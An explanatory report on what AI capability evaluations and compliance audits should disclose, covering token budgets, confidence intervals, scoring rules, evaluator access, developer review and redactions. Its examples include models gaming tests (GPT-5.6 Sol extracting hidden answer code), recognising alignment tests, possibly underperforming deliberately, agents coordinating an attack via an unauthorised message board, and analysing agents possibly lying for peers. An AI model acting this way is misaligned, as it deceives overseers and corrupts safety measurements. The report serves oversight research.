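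An audit report should also state the budget for each test, usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When that happens, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe the score as a lower bound.

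Testers can also make a model look better than it is. If they adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, and then report its score on those questions, the score overstates how well it would do on new ones. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

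This precaution makes the reported score less precise because fewer questions count towards it. A 100-question test would leave perhaps 25. If the model got 20 of them right, its score would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 91%. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A report should therefore give the size of each set, so that readers can check both for tuning on the final questions and for a final set too small to support a conclusion.

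A human baseline shows what a score means in practice. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

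The report should also describe the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues ask auditors to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the evaluators recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use and whether anyone paid them to do well. Unmotivated people with no internet access would score poorly, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison.

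### How many runs, and how the testers counted them

The number of runs matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 30 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

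(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 runs, the model could still succeed up to about 9.5% of the time. With 300 runs, the limit falls to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same limits.

Whether a 9.5% success rate is alarming depends on how many times an attacker can try. Ten attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the attacker would need about 100 attempts for the same chance, which may be feasible if each takes a few minutes and nobody is watching. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate.

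A report should explain the formula's limits. Thirty runs of a single task give evidence about that task only. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble an attacker's. Three hundred runs with a poor prompt would put a tight limit on how often that prompt works, but not on how often a skilled attacker's better prompt would.

When a model does succeed at some tasks, the scoring rule can decide the result. This happened in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught it cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same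 kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR published the estimate under three scoring rules.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

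Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure denies the model credit for work it didn't do, but the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success may be fair when testing whether the model can reach a goal by any means, but not when testing whether it can do the work. Discarding the attempts, though seemingly neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

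METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Because METR explained this, readers can see that its conclusion rests largely on evidence other than its own measurement. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would have followed its standard method but misled many people. Even the lowest figure depends on METR catching the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule.

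OpenAI describes an earlier, less extreme case in which METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about six after human reviewers excluded successes the model had gained by exploiting flaws in the tasks. OpenAI wants reports to show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

Many tests now use a second AI model to grade the answers, which adds a possible source of error. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise answers from models of their own family and score them more generously. They want the report to name the grading model, describe its instructions and state how closely its grades matched those of human experts. With human graders, readers need to know how often the graders disagreed and whether they knew which answers came from a model.

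Confidence intervals guard against reading too much into small differences between scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian member of the international AAIMES Network, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If another model scores 87%, the intervals overlap and the second model may not be better. Overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, though. If both answered the same questions, evaluators can compare them question by question, which often reveals a difference that the separate intervals don't show.

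### Did the model recognise the test, and did the plan change?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the runs without that threat. It may have answered honestly because of that suspicion. Readers who saw only the scores would have missed this possibility.

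The International Network recommends reporting any signs of test awareness that a model puts into words, along with their likely effect on the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. "We found no signs of test awareness" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, especially if the report doesn't state how many transcripts the evaluators read or whether they could see the model's reasoning.

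Finally, evaluators should disclose how the evaluation departed from its plan. They make many small choices, and can make them after seeing the results, even without meaning to deceive anyone. They might try eight prompts and report only the one with the most convenient score, or raise the threshold for "dangerous" after the model has exceeded it. To detect this, readers need a plan dated before the test, ideally published or lodged with someone credible, and a list of later changes with reasons. Some changes are improvements. Evaluators who find a broken question should remove it, but report the score with and without it.

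McCaslin and colleagues say reports should state what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, and whether anyone recorded this in advance. Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of this kind in the three reports they examined.

### How the guidance compares

STREAM is the most demanding of the three documents. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat (three), test construction and grading (nine), elicitation (three), the model's performance (three), baselines (five) and interpretation of the results (five). The last group includes how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether its members disagreed. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so not all apply to every test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report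 insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion.

By that standard, all three reports that Reed and colleagues examined were insufficient. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report provided the minimum information, but none did so for the other seven, which included full details of elicitation. The best-reported tests in the o3 and Claude reports met 11 criteria at least in part, and the best-reported test in the Gemini report met five. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. The developers had published them before STREAM existed. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

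| | STREAM | International Network | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | Researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and one independent | Government bodies of nine countries and the EU | An AI developer |
| Scope | Reporting of chemical and biological question sets | Running automated tests that already exist | Outside tests of abilities and safeguards, including long tasks with tools |
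| Elicitation | Methods in detail, with limits on time and tokens | Every change to prompts and settings; separate questions for tuning | Harness, tools, budget and cost |
| Human baseline | Required, or a reason for leaving it out | Evaluators should consider one | Not on its list |
| Runs and uncertainty | Number of runs and an interval | Several trials per question and an interval | Number of attempts; no interval on its list |
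| Cheating and test recognition | No criterion | Look for both; report recognition if the model expresses it | Report the checks and their effect on scores |
| Plan fixed in advance | State whether evaluators registered their interpretation | Described as best practice | Only the choice of harness, for some comparisons |

These differences partly reflect who wrote each document and when. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues focused on question sets, where a model can't easily cheat by breaking into the grading software. A year later, OpenAI was writing about models that work with tools for hours. Its advice on harnesses and cheating is the most useful of the three for testing them. A report on such a test could meet every STREAM criterion without disclosing that the model had cheated.

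OpenAI also has a stake in the rules. It wants evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding software. This is reasonable for testing what OpenAI's users can do, but the playbook also suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' models, where it could favour OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents such practices as a foundation for common standards. If governments adopted the playbook's list unchanged, they would leave out human baselines and confidence intervals, which help readers see when a reassuring result is weak.

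STREAM was written partly by staff of organisations that design or run evaluations, who may benefit if developers need more evaluations. But it drew on consultation with 23 experts, some at AI companies, and is meant to require little work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. The International Network has less obvious commercial interests. Its document is narrower than its title suggests, though, because it excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps real people, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

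All three describe good reporting or good practice, and none certifies a model as safe. A developer could earn full marks under STREAM for thoroughly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that full reporting at least lets an expert see that the test was bad.

### What a compliance audit should disclose

Auditors who check a company's conduct have much less guidance than those who test models. OpenAI defines an "assessment" as a broader judgement that may draw on documents, interviews and a review of processes, but its list of disclosures covers only model tests. Here too, each disclosure should let readers detect a particular error.

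An audit report should first state the criteria the auditor applied. A company may revise its frontier AI framework several times a year, and an auditor who checks only the latest version could miss a broken promise that the company has since deleted. The report should name the versions the auditor checked and the dates they were in force. It should also explain how the auditor interpreted vague commitments. If a framework promises "adequate" security, the auditor has to decide what counts as adequate, and a generous reading can turn a failure into a pass.

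Auditors rarely read every record, so the report should state how many records existed, how many the auditor checked and who picked them. Suppose a company made 200 decisions that needed a safety review, and the auditor picked 30 at random and found a review for each. At one-sided 95% confidence, the company could still have skipped the review for as many as 17 of the 200. If the company picked the 30, the auditor can infer very little about the rest. The auditor should also explain how it knew that the list of 200 was complete, for example by comparing it with technical logs of when models went into use, because no sample can include decisions that the company left off the list.

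A random sample isn't always the right choice. If only four of the 200 decisions concerned the company's most capable models, the auditor should check all four, because a sample of 30 would probably miss most of them.

The report should state how many people the auditors interviewed, what their roles were, who selected them, and whether managers or company lawyers were present. An auditor who speaks only to the heads of safety teams may hear how the process should work without learning that engineers skip it under pressure. The report should also identify conclusions that rest on interviews alone, because staff saying that they review every model is weaker evidence than signed and dated reviews.

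The report should describe how the auditor tested the company's controls, since auditors can use the word "tested" for very different amounts of work. For example, a company may require approval before anyone runs a new model internally. Reading the rule shows only that it exists. Inspecting past approvals shows that staff followed it in the cases on file. Asking an engineer to try to start a model without approval shows whether the system blocks someone who ignores the rule, at least on the day of the test.

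The report should state the auditor's threshold for a material deviation, which the Illinois law does not define. Suppose an auditor finds that staff completed 12 safety reviews late and skipped one. If the auditor counts a lapse as material only when it could have changed a decision to release a model, the report may omit the 12 late reviews. Readers who know the threshold, and that 12 lapses fell below it, can decide whether those lapses form a pattern. The auditor should set the threshold before looking at the records, just as an evaluator should set a danger threshold before running a test.

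### Would full disclosure let developers train to the test?

Publishing a test in full can make its results unreliable. The questions may end up in later models' training data, and those models can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. A developer might also train on the questions deliberately. The AAIMES Network warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so only withholding a large share of a test would substantially reduce the risk.

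Tests of dangerous abilities create a different incentive, because a model looks safer if it scores low. A developer could train its model to refuse or fail the test's questions about biological weapons while leaving the underlying knowledge in place, or adjust its safeguards to stop only the attacks that testers have published. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars as a warning. AI tests would be open to the same abuse if developers knew exactly what was in them.

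The objection is strong against publishing test questions and successful attacks, but it hardly affects most of the disclosures above. A developer can't train a model to exploit the number of runs, the width of a confidence interval or the date of a plan. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single sample question also carries little risk. A company facing a compliance audit could similarly tidy up its records if it learned in advance which ones the auditor would check, but the auditor can avoid this by describing the sample only after the audit.

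The usual advice on test questions is to keep some of them secret. The AAIMES Network suggests comparing a model's scores on the public and secret parts of a test. If the parts are equally hard and a model scores 85% on the public questions but 60% on the secret ones, it was probably trained on the public ones or very similar ones. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish only the results.

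When tasks are secret, outsiders can't find the ambiguous questions and wrong answers that they might spot in a public test. The tasks may also no longer be secret after their first use, because when evaluators reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record the questions. A report should state how often the evaluators had used the tasks before and whether the developer could have kept copies.

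Delayed release avoids some of these problems. Evaluators can publish a set of tasks once they have replaced it, so outsiders can check whether the tasks were fair. But the check comes after the developer has released the model, and writing new tasks every few months is expensive. Delayed release also doesn't work for tasks that would help someone make a weapon, because they will still be just as dangerous when they are published.

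For those questions, and for sensitive details of elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer or evaluator give the withheld material to an independent expert, such as a government AI institute, which then publishes a statement about it. Under STREAM, this meets the criterion. The statement needs to name the expert and specify what they examined, because an expert who read a two-page summary can vouch for much less than one who read the questions and the transcripts.

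How much an audit report should withhold remains unsettled. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network agreed in 2025 that evaluators should report their methods, choices and reasons, but left open which information to withhold. The network's later post on disclosure suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need to know about weaknesses to fix them. But developers could also use those details to train their models to pass the test. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the developer enough detail to fix a weakness, withholding some of the attacks that exposed it, and then using those attacks to check whether the fix works more generally.

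## What should a report say about access and about what was withheld?

Even a full account of an auditor's methods can mislead readers who don't know what the developer let the auditor see. "We found no evidence that the model can plan a cyberattack" is a much stronger statement from a team that spent three months with the model and its training records than from one that spent a week querying the public version.

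### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens inside the model, and white-box access gives a full view and more freedom to alter the model.

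An evaluator who gets no access before release has to test the public version. Its safeguards may block the test questions, and usage limits may prevent the evaluator from running enough tests for a firm result. By the time the tests reveal any danger, the public will already have the model.

Black-box access before release is much more useful if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This lets the evaluator estimate what a criminal could get out of the model after defeating the safeguards. An evaluator that can also switch the safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers) on and off can measure how much they help. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. But black-box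 testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that such testing is unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and grey-box access can let the evaluator read these probabilities. Suppose a model would pick the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the dangerous one in 100 tries, while one who sees the probabilities can read the 1% from a single query. Seeing the probabilities helps less on long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. This can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so a low score afterwards is better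 evidence that the model lacks the ability.

White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and sometimes find dangerous behaviour that never appeared in its outputs. It also gives them the best chance of reconstructing the model. Developers can reduce that risk by allowing white-box access only on their premises or through an interface that keeps the model on their servers.

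An auditor needs access to logs, documents and staff to learn how a company behaves, because access to a model reveals little about that. Records of computing use can expose a training run that nobody mentioned. Decision logs and meeting notes show what managers knew when they approved a release, though Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors also need to know who wrote a document and what incentives they had. A risk assessment by a team whose product was about to launch deserves more suspicion than one by a team with no stake in the launch date. Interviews with staff can reveal habits that nobody writes down.

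Developers can also share their own test results in more or less detail. At a minimum, a developer can give a yes-or-no assurance. In an earlier evaluation, for example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With more detail, a developer can share its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, or its full reports and transcripts. Only the transcripts let an auditor check whether the developer scored the model correctly.

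The report should also state how long the auditor had. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime.

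Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and amount of information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in abilities, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the results. They match these levels to three phrases in the Code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. On their reading, "best practice" corresponds to AL1, so a developer could boast of giving evaluators "best practice" access when it had given them very little. A report that lists the access evaluators actually had avoids this confusion.

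### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues cover whole audits, including checks on how the company is run. Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off; reasoning traces; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
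| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff across several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
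| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company; short-notice inspections; several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The lower two levels and the upper two differ most in how far the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is lying. Suppose a company tells its auditor that it has trained nothing more powerful than the model being audited. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts this. At AAL-2, it checks records of how the company allocated its computing power, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, it continuously accounts for the company's computing use, and at AAL-4 it also tests the hardware for signs of tampering.

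Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They think AAL-4 could be used to check whether the US and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

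A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are poor. Conclusions also go out of date, because developers often change their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and which changes would call for a new assessment.

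The levels are a useful shorthand, but an audit may not fit any of them neatly. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident lasted six days on site, much less than a typical AAL-1 audit. Yet the investigators received internal records of a kind and quantity that AAL-1 wouldn't normally include, all about one incident. Calling this work AAL-1 or AAL-2 would mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee auditors, and until one exists, auditors can choose their own labels. A report should therefore detail the auditors' access even if it also gives a level.

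### What METR disclosed about its access

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed account of access, starting with who set the scope. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. METR discloses that it added the last one, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour, at OpenAI's request. The question was reasonable, but a "yes" could shift some of the blame away from the models. Because METR disclosed the request, readers can take it into account when they weigh the answer.

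METR also lists what it did not examine, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR's report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier argued that independent researchers should trace such behaviour to its causes in training and assess the developer's fixes, work it said could take weeks or months.

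The investigators worked mainly from messages that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board and from transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. Their access grew over three visits.

| Visit | Records METR received | What METR knew about their completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; about 150,000 message-board entries, then all 1.2 million | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
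| 5–6 August | The same records, with staff to explain them | The transcripts covered a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had | The transcripts covered the vast majority of the agents involved |

Who selected the records mattered a great deal. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to follow the known attack, but it could miss agents whose activity didn't match the search terms. To test this, METR took 15 messages related to the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. It found only three in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and in a larger check it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. METR then specified what it would need to verify a fuller set, and OpenAI supplied most of it.

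For the final set, METR drew 100 messages at random. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believes that agents in the set also wrote six others. It concludes that agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant message-board activity. That is a fair best estimate, but slightly stronger than the sample guarantees, because with 99 of 100 messages attributed to these agents, the true share could be as low as about 95% at one-sided 95% confidence. The sample also came from the main message board, so it provides no evidence about agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR says that some communication happened elsewhere, though probably a small minority.

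METR could not question the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for what they wanted. They asked to speak with researchers investigating the incident and spoke with nine in some depth.

Throughout the report, METR uses phrases such as "OpenAI stated" and "OpenAI attested" to mark claims that rely on OpenAI's word. These include OpenAI's reason for starting the period on 26 June and its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. METR adds that it noticed no evidence of redaction. If it had written only that the transcripts were unredacted, readers would have thought METR had confirmed this itself.

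METR also discloses a weakness in its analysis. The AI agents that did much of the work were running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents often sided with the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and it cannot rule out that they lied. OpenAI gave METR free credits for the model, which METR values at about $400,000, and raised METR's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Computing power is also a form of access, because the team could not have got through the transcripts in six days without it.

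### Gaps that an auditor should explain

A report should list the auditor's main requests, what the developer supplied, what it refused and why. It should also name relevant matters the auditor never asked about, because "We received everything we asked for" may only mean that the auditor asked for very little.

The reason for a gap affects how much readers should worry about it. A company may refuse to hand over a document, may never have written it, or may need a month to find it. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, that is, treat the refusal as a sign that the material would have been unfavourable. They also want a fair process for settling disputes, because otherwise an auditor could penalise a company for turning down an unreasonable request. The rule on adverse inferences would hardly apply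 to the model that METR could not question, if OpenAI had indeed cut off everyone's access to it.

Some gaps result from a choice between completeness and speed. On 3 August, METR gave OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data but offered to proceed with what it had if it could describe the limitations clearly. OpenAI chose to proceed, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time. After METR warned in its next draft that it might be missing important events, OpenAI invited the team back to see a fuller set of data. Stating a limitation in a draft can therefore give the developer a reason to fill the gap before publication.

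### What auditors need to keep from developers

Auditors have secrets of their own. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict using sets. Let P_M be the information that the developer wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from it. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

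P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

If the developer also wants information from the evaluator (R_M) that the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E), so that P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, this is called a mutual privacy problem. For example, the evaluator may want a version of the model without safeguards, while the developer wants to see the test questions to check the evaluator's results.

An evaluator may need to hide its methods and scoring as well as its questions, because a developer could use any of them to train a model to score well. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully secret one, because of the risk that questions would end up in training data.

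Developers can sometimes keep details secret without depriving readers of much useful information. They may not want to reveal details of a model version, for example, but evaluators need to know that they tested the version on sale. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary code that identifies it without describing it. A dishonest developer could still give two different models the same code. At AAL-2, auditors would guard against this by comparing the statistical behaviour of the model they tested with that of the released one.

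Working on the developer's premises protects the developer's secrets much better than the auditor's. METR's team wrote part of its first draft at OpenAI, received a copy from OpenAI the next morning, and ran its analysis on OpenAI's model. A company in that position could learn which leads an investigator was following, whether or not anyone at OpenAI did. A report should state whether the developer could see the auditor's questions, searches or notes during the work.

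Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

### What Illinois lets developers restrict and remove

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish under the act. But the developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, its confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, require auditors to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality requirements.

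These restrictions can affect the quality of an audit. Suppose an auditor reads 300 committee minutes in a locked room and may not take notes. If someone interviewed later contradicts the minutes, the auditor has to rely on memory or ask to see them again. Someone who reviews the audit later will have little to check. The act doesn't expressly require the auditor to disclose such restrictions, but a good description of the methodology would include them.

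After the audit, the developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The published version must describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, as far as the reason for it allows. "We removed two paragraphs on how we store model weights, to protect cybersecurity" would probably be enough. An unexplained black bar would not be enough unless even describing the missing text would cause harm.

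The developer must publish this version with a high-level summary of the findings, and must keep the full text while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance should discourage the developer from summarizing a critical report too favorably, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Even the state may not see the full report. The developer sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the clause that lets them request access to the report also allows redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but the act doesn't explain how.

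The same exemption covers an auditor's working papers and notes if they reach the state. A journalist who suspected that an auditor had ignored a serious problem could not get the notes through an Illinois public-records request. The exemption is reasonable because the notes may contain the secrets that justified the redactions, and developers would resist giving them to officials who might have to release them. But it also prevents the public from checking the redacted report against the auditor's evidence.

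### Hazardous details and unfavourable findings

If an auditor can state a finding without the dangerous detail, the report should include the finding and withhold only the detail. For example, the auditor can report that the safeguards failed in 12 of 40 attempts to get help with a nerve agent. Readers then learn how well the safeguards work, and nobody gets help making a weapon. The prompts that got past the safeguards and the model's answers should stay secret, but if the developer also removes the number, it protects only its own reputation.

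The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under this approach, evaluators should clearly state the purpose and methods of their work, so that others can trust it and compare it with other evaluations. They should withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and what they learned about getting around safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep tests valid. Disclosure is the default, and evaluators need a specific reason for each omission. An evaluator who starts from confidentiality and asks what is safe to release will probably publish much less.

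The approach is less useful for trade secrets. AISI's examples of what to withhold all concern misuse or spoiled tests, whereas METR usually cites intellectual property as the reason for the redactions it marks in its report. Outsiders can often see why a recipe for a weapon is dangerous, but they can rarely judge whether a technical detail would help a competitor.

Security findings are harder to disclose. If an auditor discovers that outsiders could steal a developer's most powerful model, publishing this before the developer fixes the problem might invite a theft. The Illinois rule on cybersecurity would probably allow the developer to remove the finding, even though it could be the most important one in the report. A better solution is to say publicly that the auditor found a serious security problem, withhold the details, and set a date for releasing more, so that readers at least know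 not to take the report as a clean result.

### Review by the developer before publication

Developers usually have a legitimate reason to read a report before the public does, because they can correct factual errors and spot details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues support giving companies a structured chance to correct errors, as long as it doesn't give them undue influence over the conclusions.

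OpenAI sent METR comments, redactions or edits for its report on four occasions between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relations with developers and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. This disclosure helps readers interpret the report, but they still can't tell which passages METR softened or how it had originally worded them.

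METR's contract with OpenAI let it describe the scope and terms of its work broadly, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Illinois allows redactions only on specified grounds, and the terms for Apollo's later work at OpenAI rule out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR's contract, as METR describes it, had neither limit. A commenter on LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US. That would require a law, because investigators have little power to insist on better terms when a company can decline to invite them.

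A report should state how many drafts the developer saw, what kinds of changes it requested, whether any conclusion changed as a result, and who had the final say. It should also disclose any problem the developer fixed between the draft and the final version. Otherwise, a developer could break a rule for 11 months, fix the problem after reading the draft, and receive a report that describes only its current compliance.

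### Redaction logs and statements by the auditor

A redaction log would list each cut's location, length, type of material and reason, along with who requested it and whether the auditor agreed. Readers could then look for patterns, and would have good reason to be suspicious if the developer made 30 cuts to the chapter on failures and none to the chapter on successes. The Illinois rule on explaining redactions would produce part of such a log, but the developer would write it and wouldn't have to record whether the auditor agreed.

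The notes throughout METR's report that mark redactions and paraphrases serve some of the same purpose. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own.

Readers can't tell from a log whether a reason such as "trade secret" is genuine. The log also doesn't cover anything the auditor left out of the first draft to avoid an argument. On both points, readers depend on the judgement of someone who has seen the full evidence.

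An auditor can state how the redactions affected its report. METR's report says on its first page that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is valuable because METR knew what was missing, and a false statement could ruin its reputation if the full version came out. But readers still have to trust the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to call a redaction unimportant.

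A redaction can also leave the auditor's conclusion intact while preventing readers from checking it. One of METR's calculations suggested that technical resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity from its records. METR believes the loss was only 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted METR's reasons, citing intellectual property. The difference is small and probably doesn't affect the main findings, but readers have to trust that METR was right to halve the figure. An auditor should therefore state separately whether the redactions change its conclusions and whether readers can still verify them.

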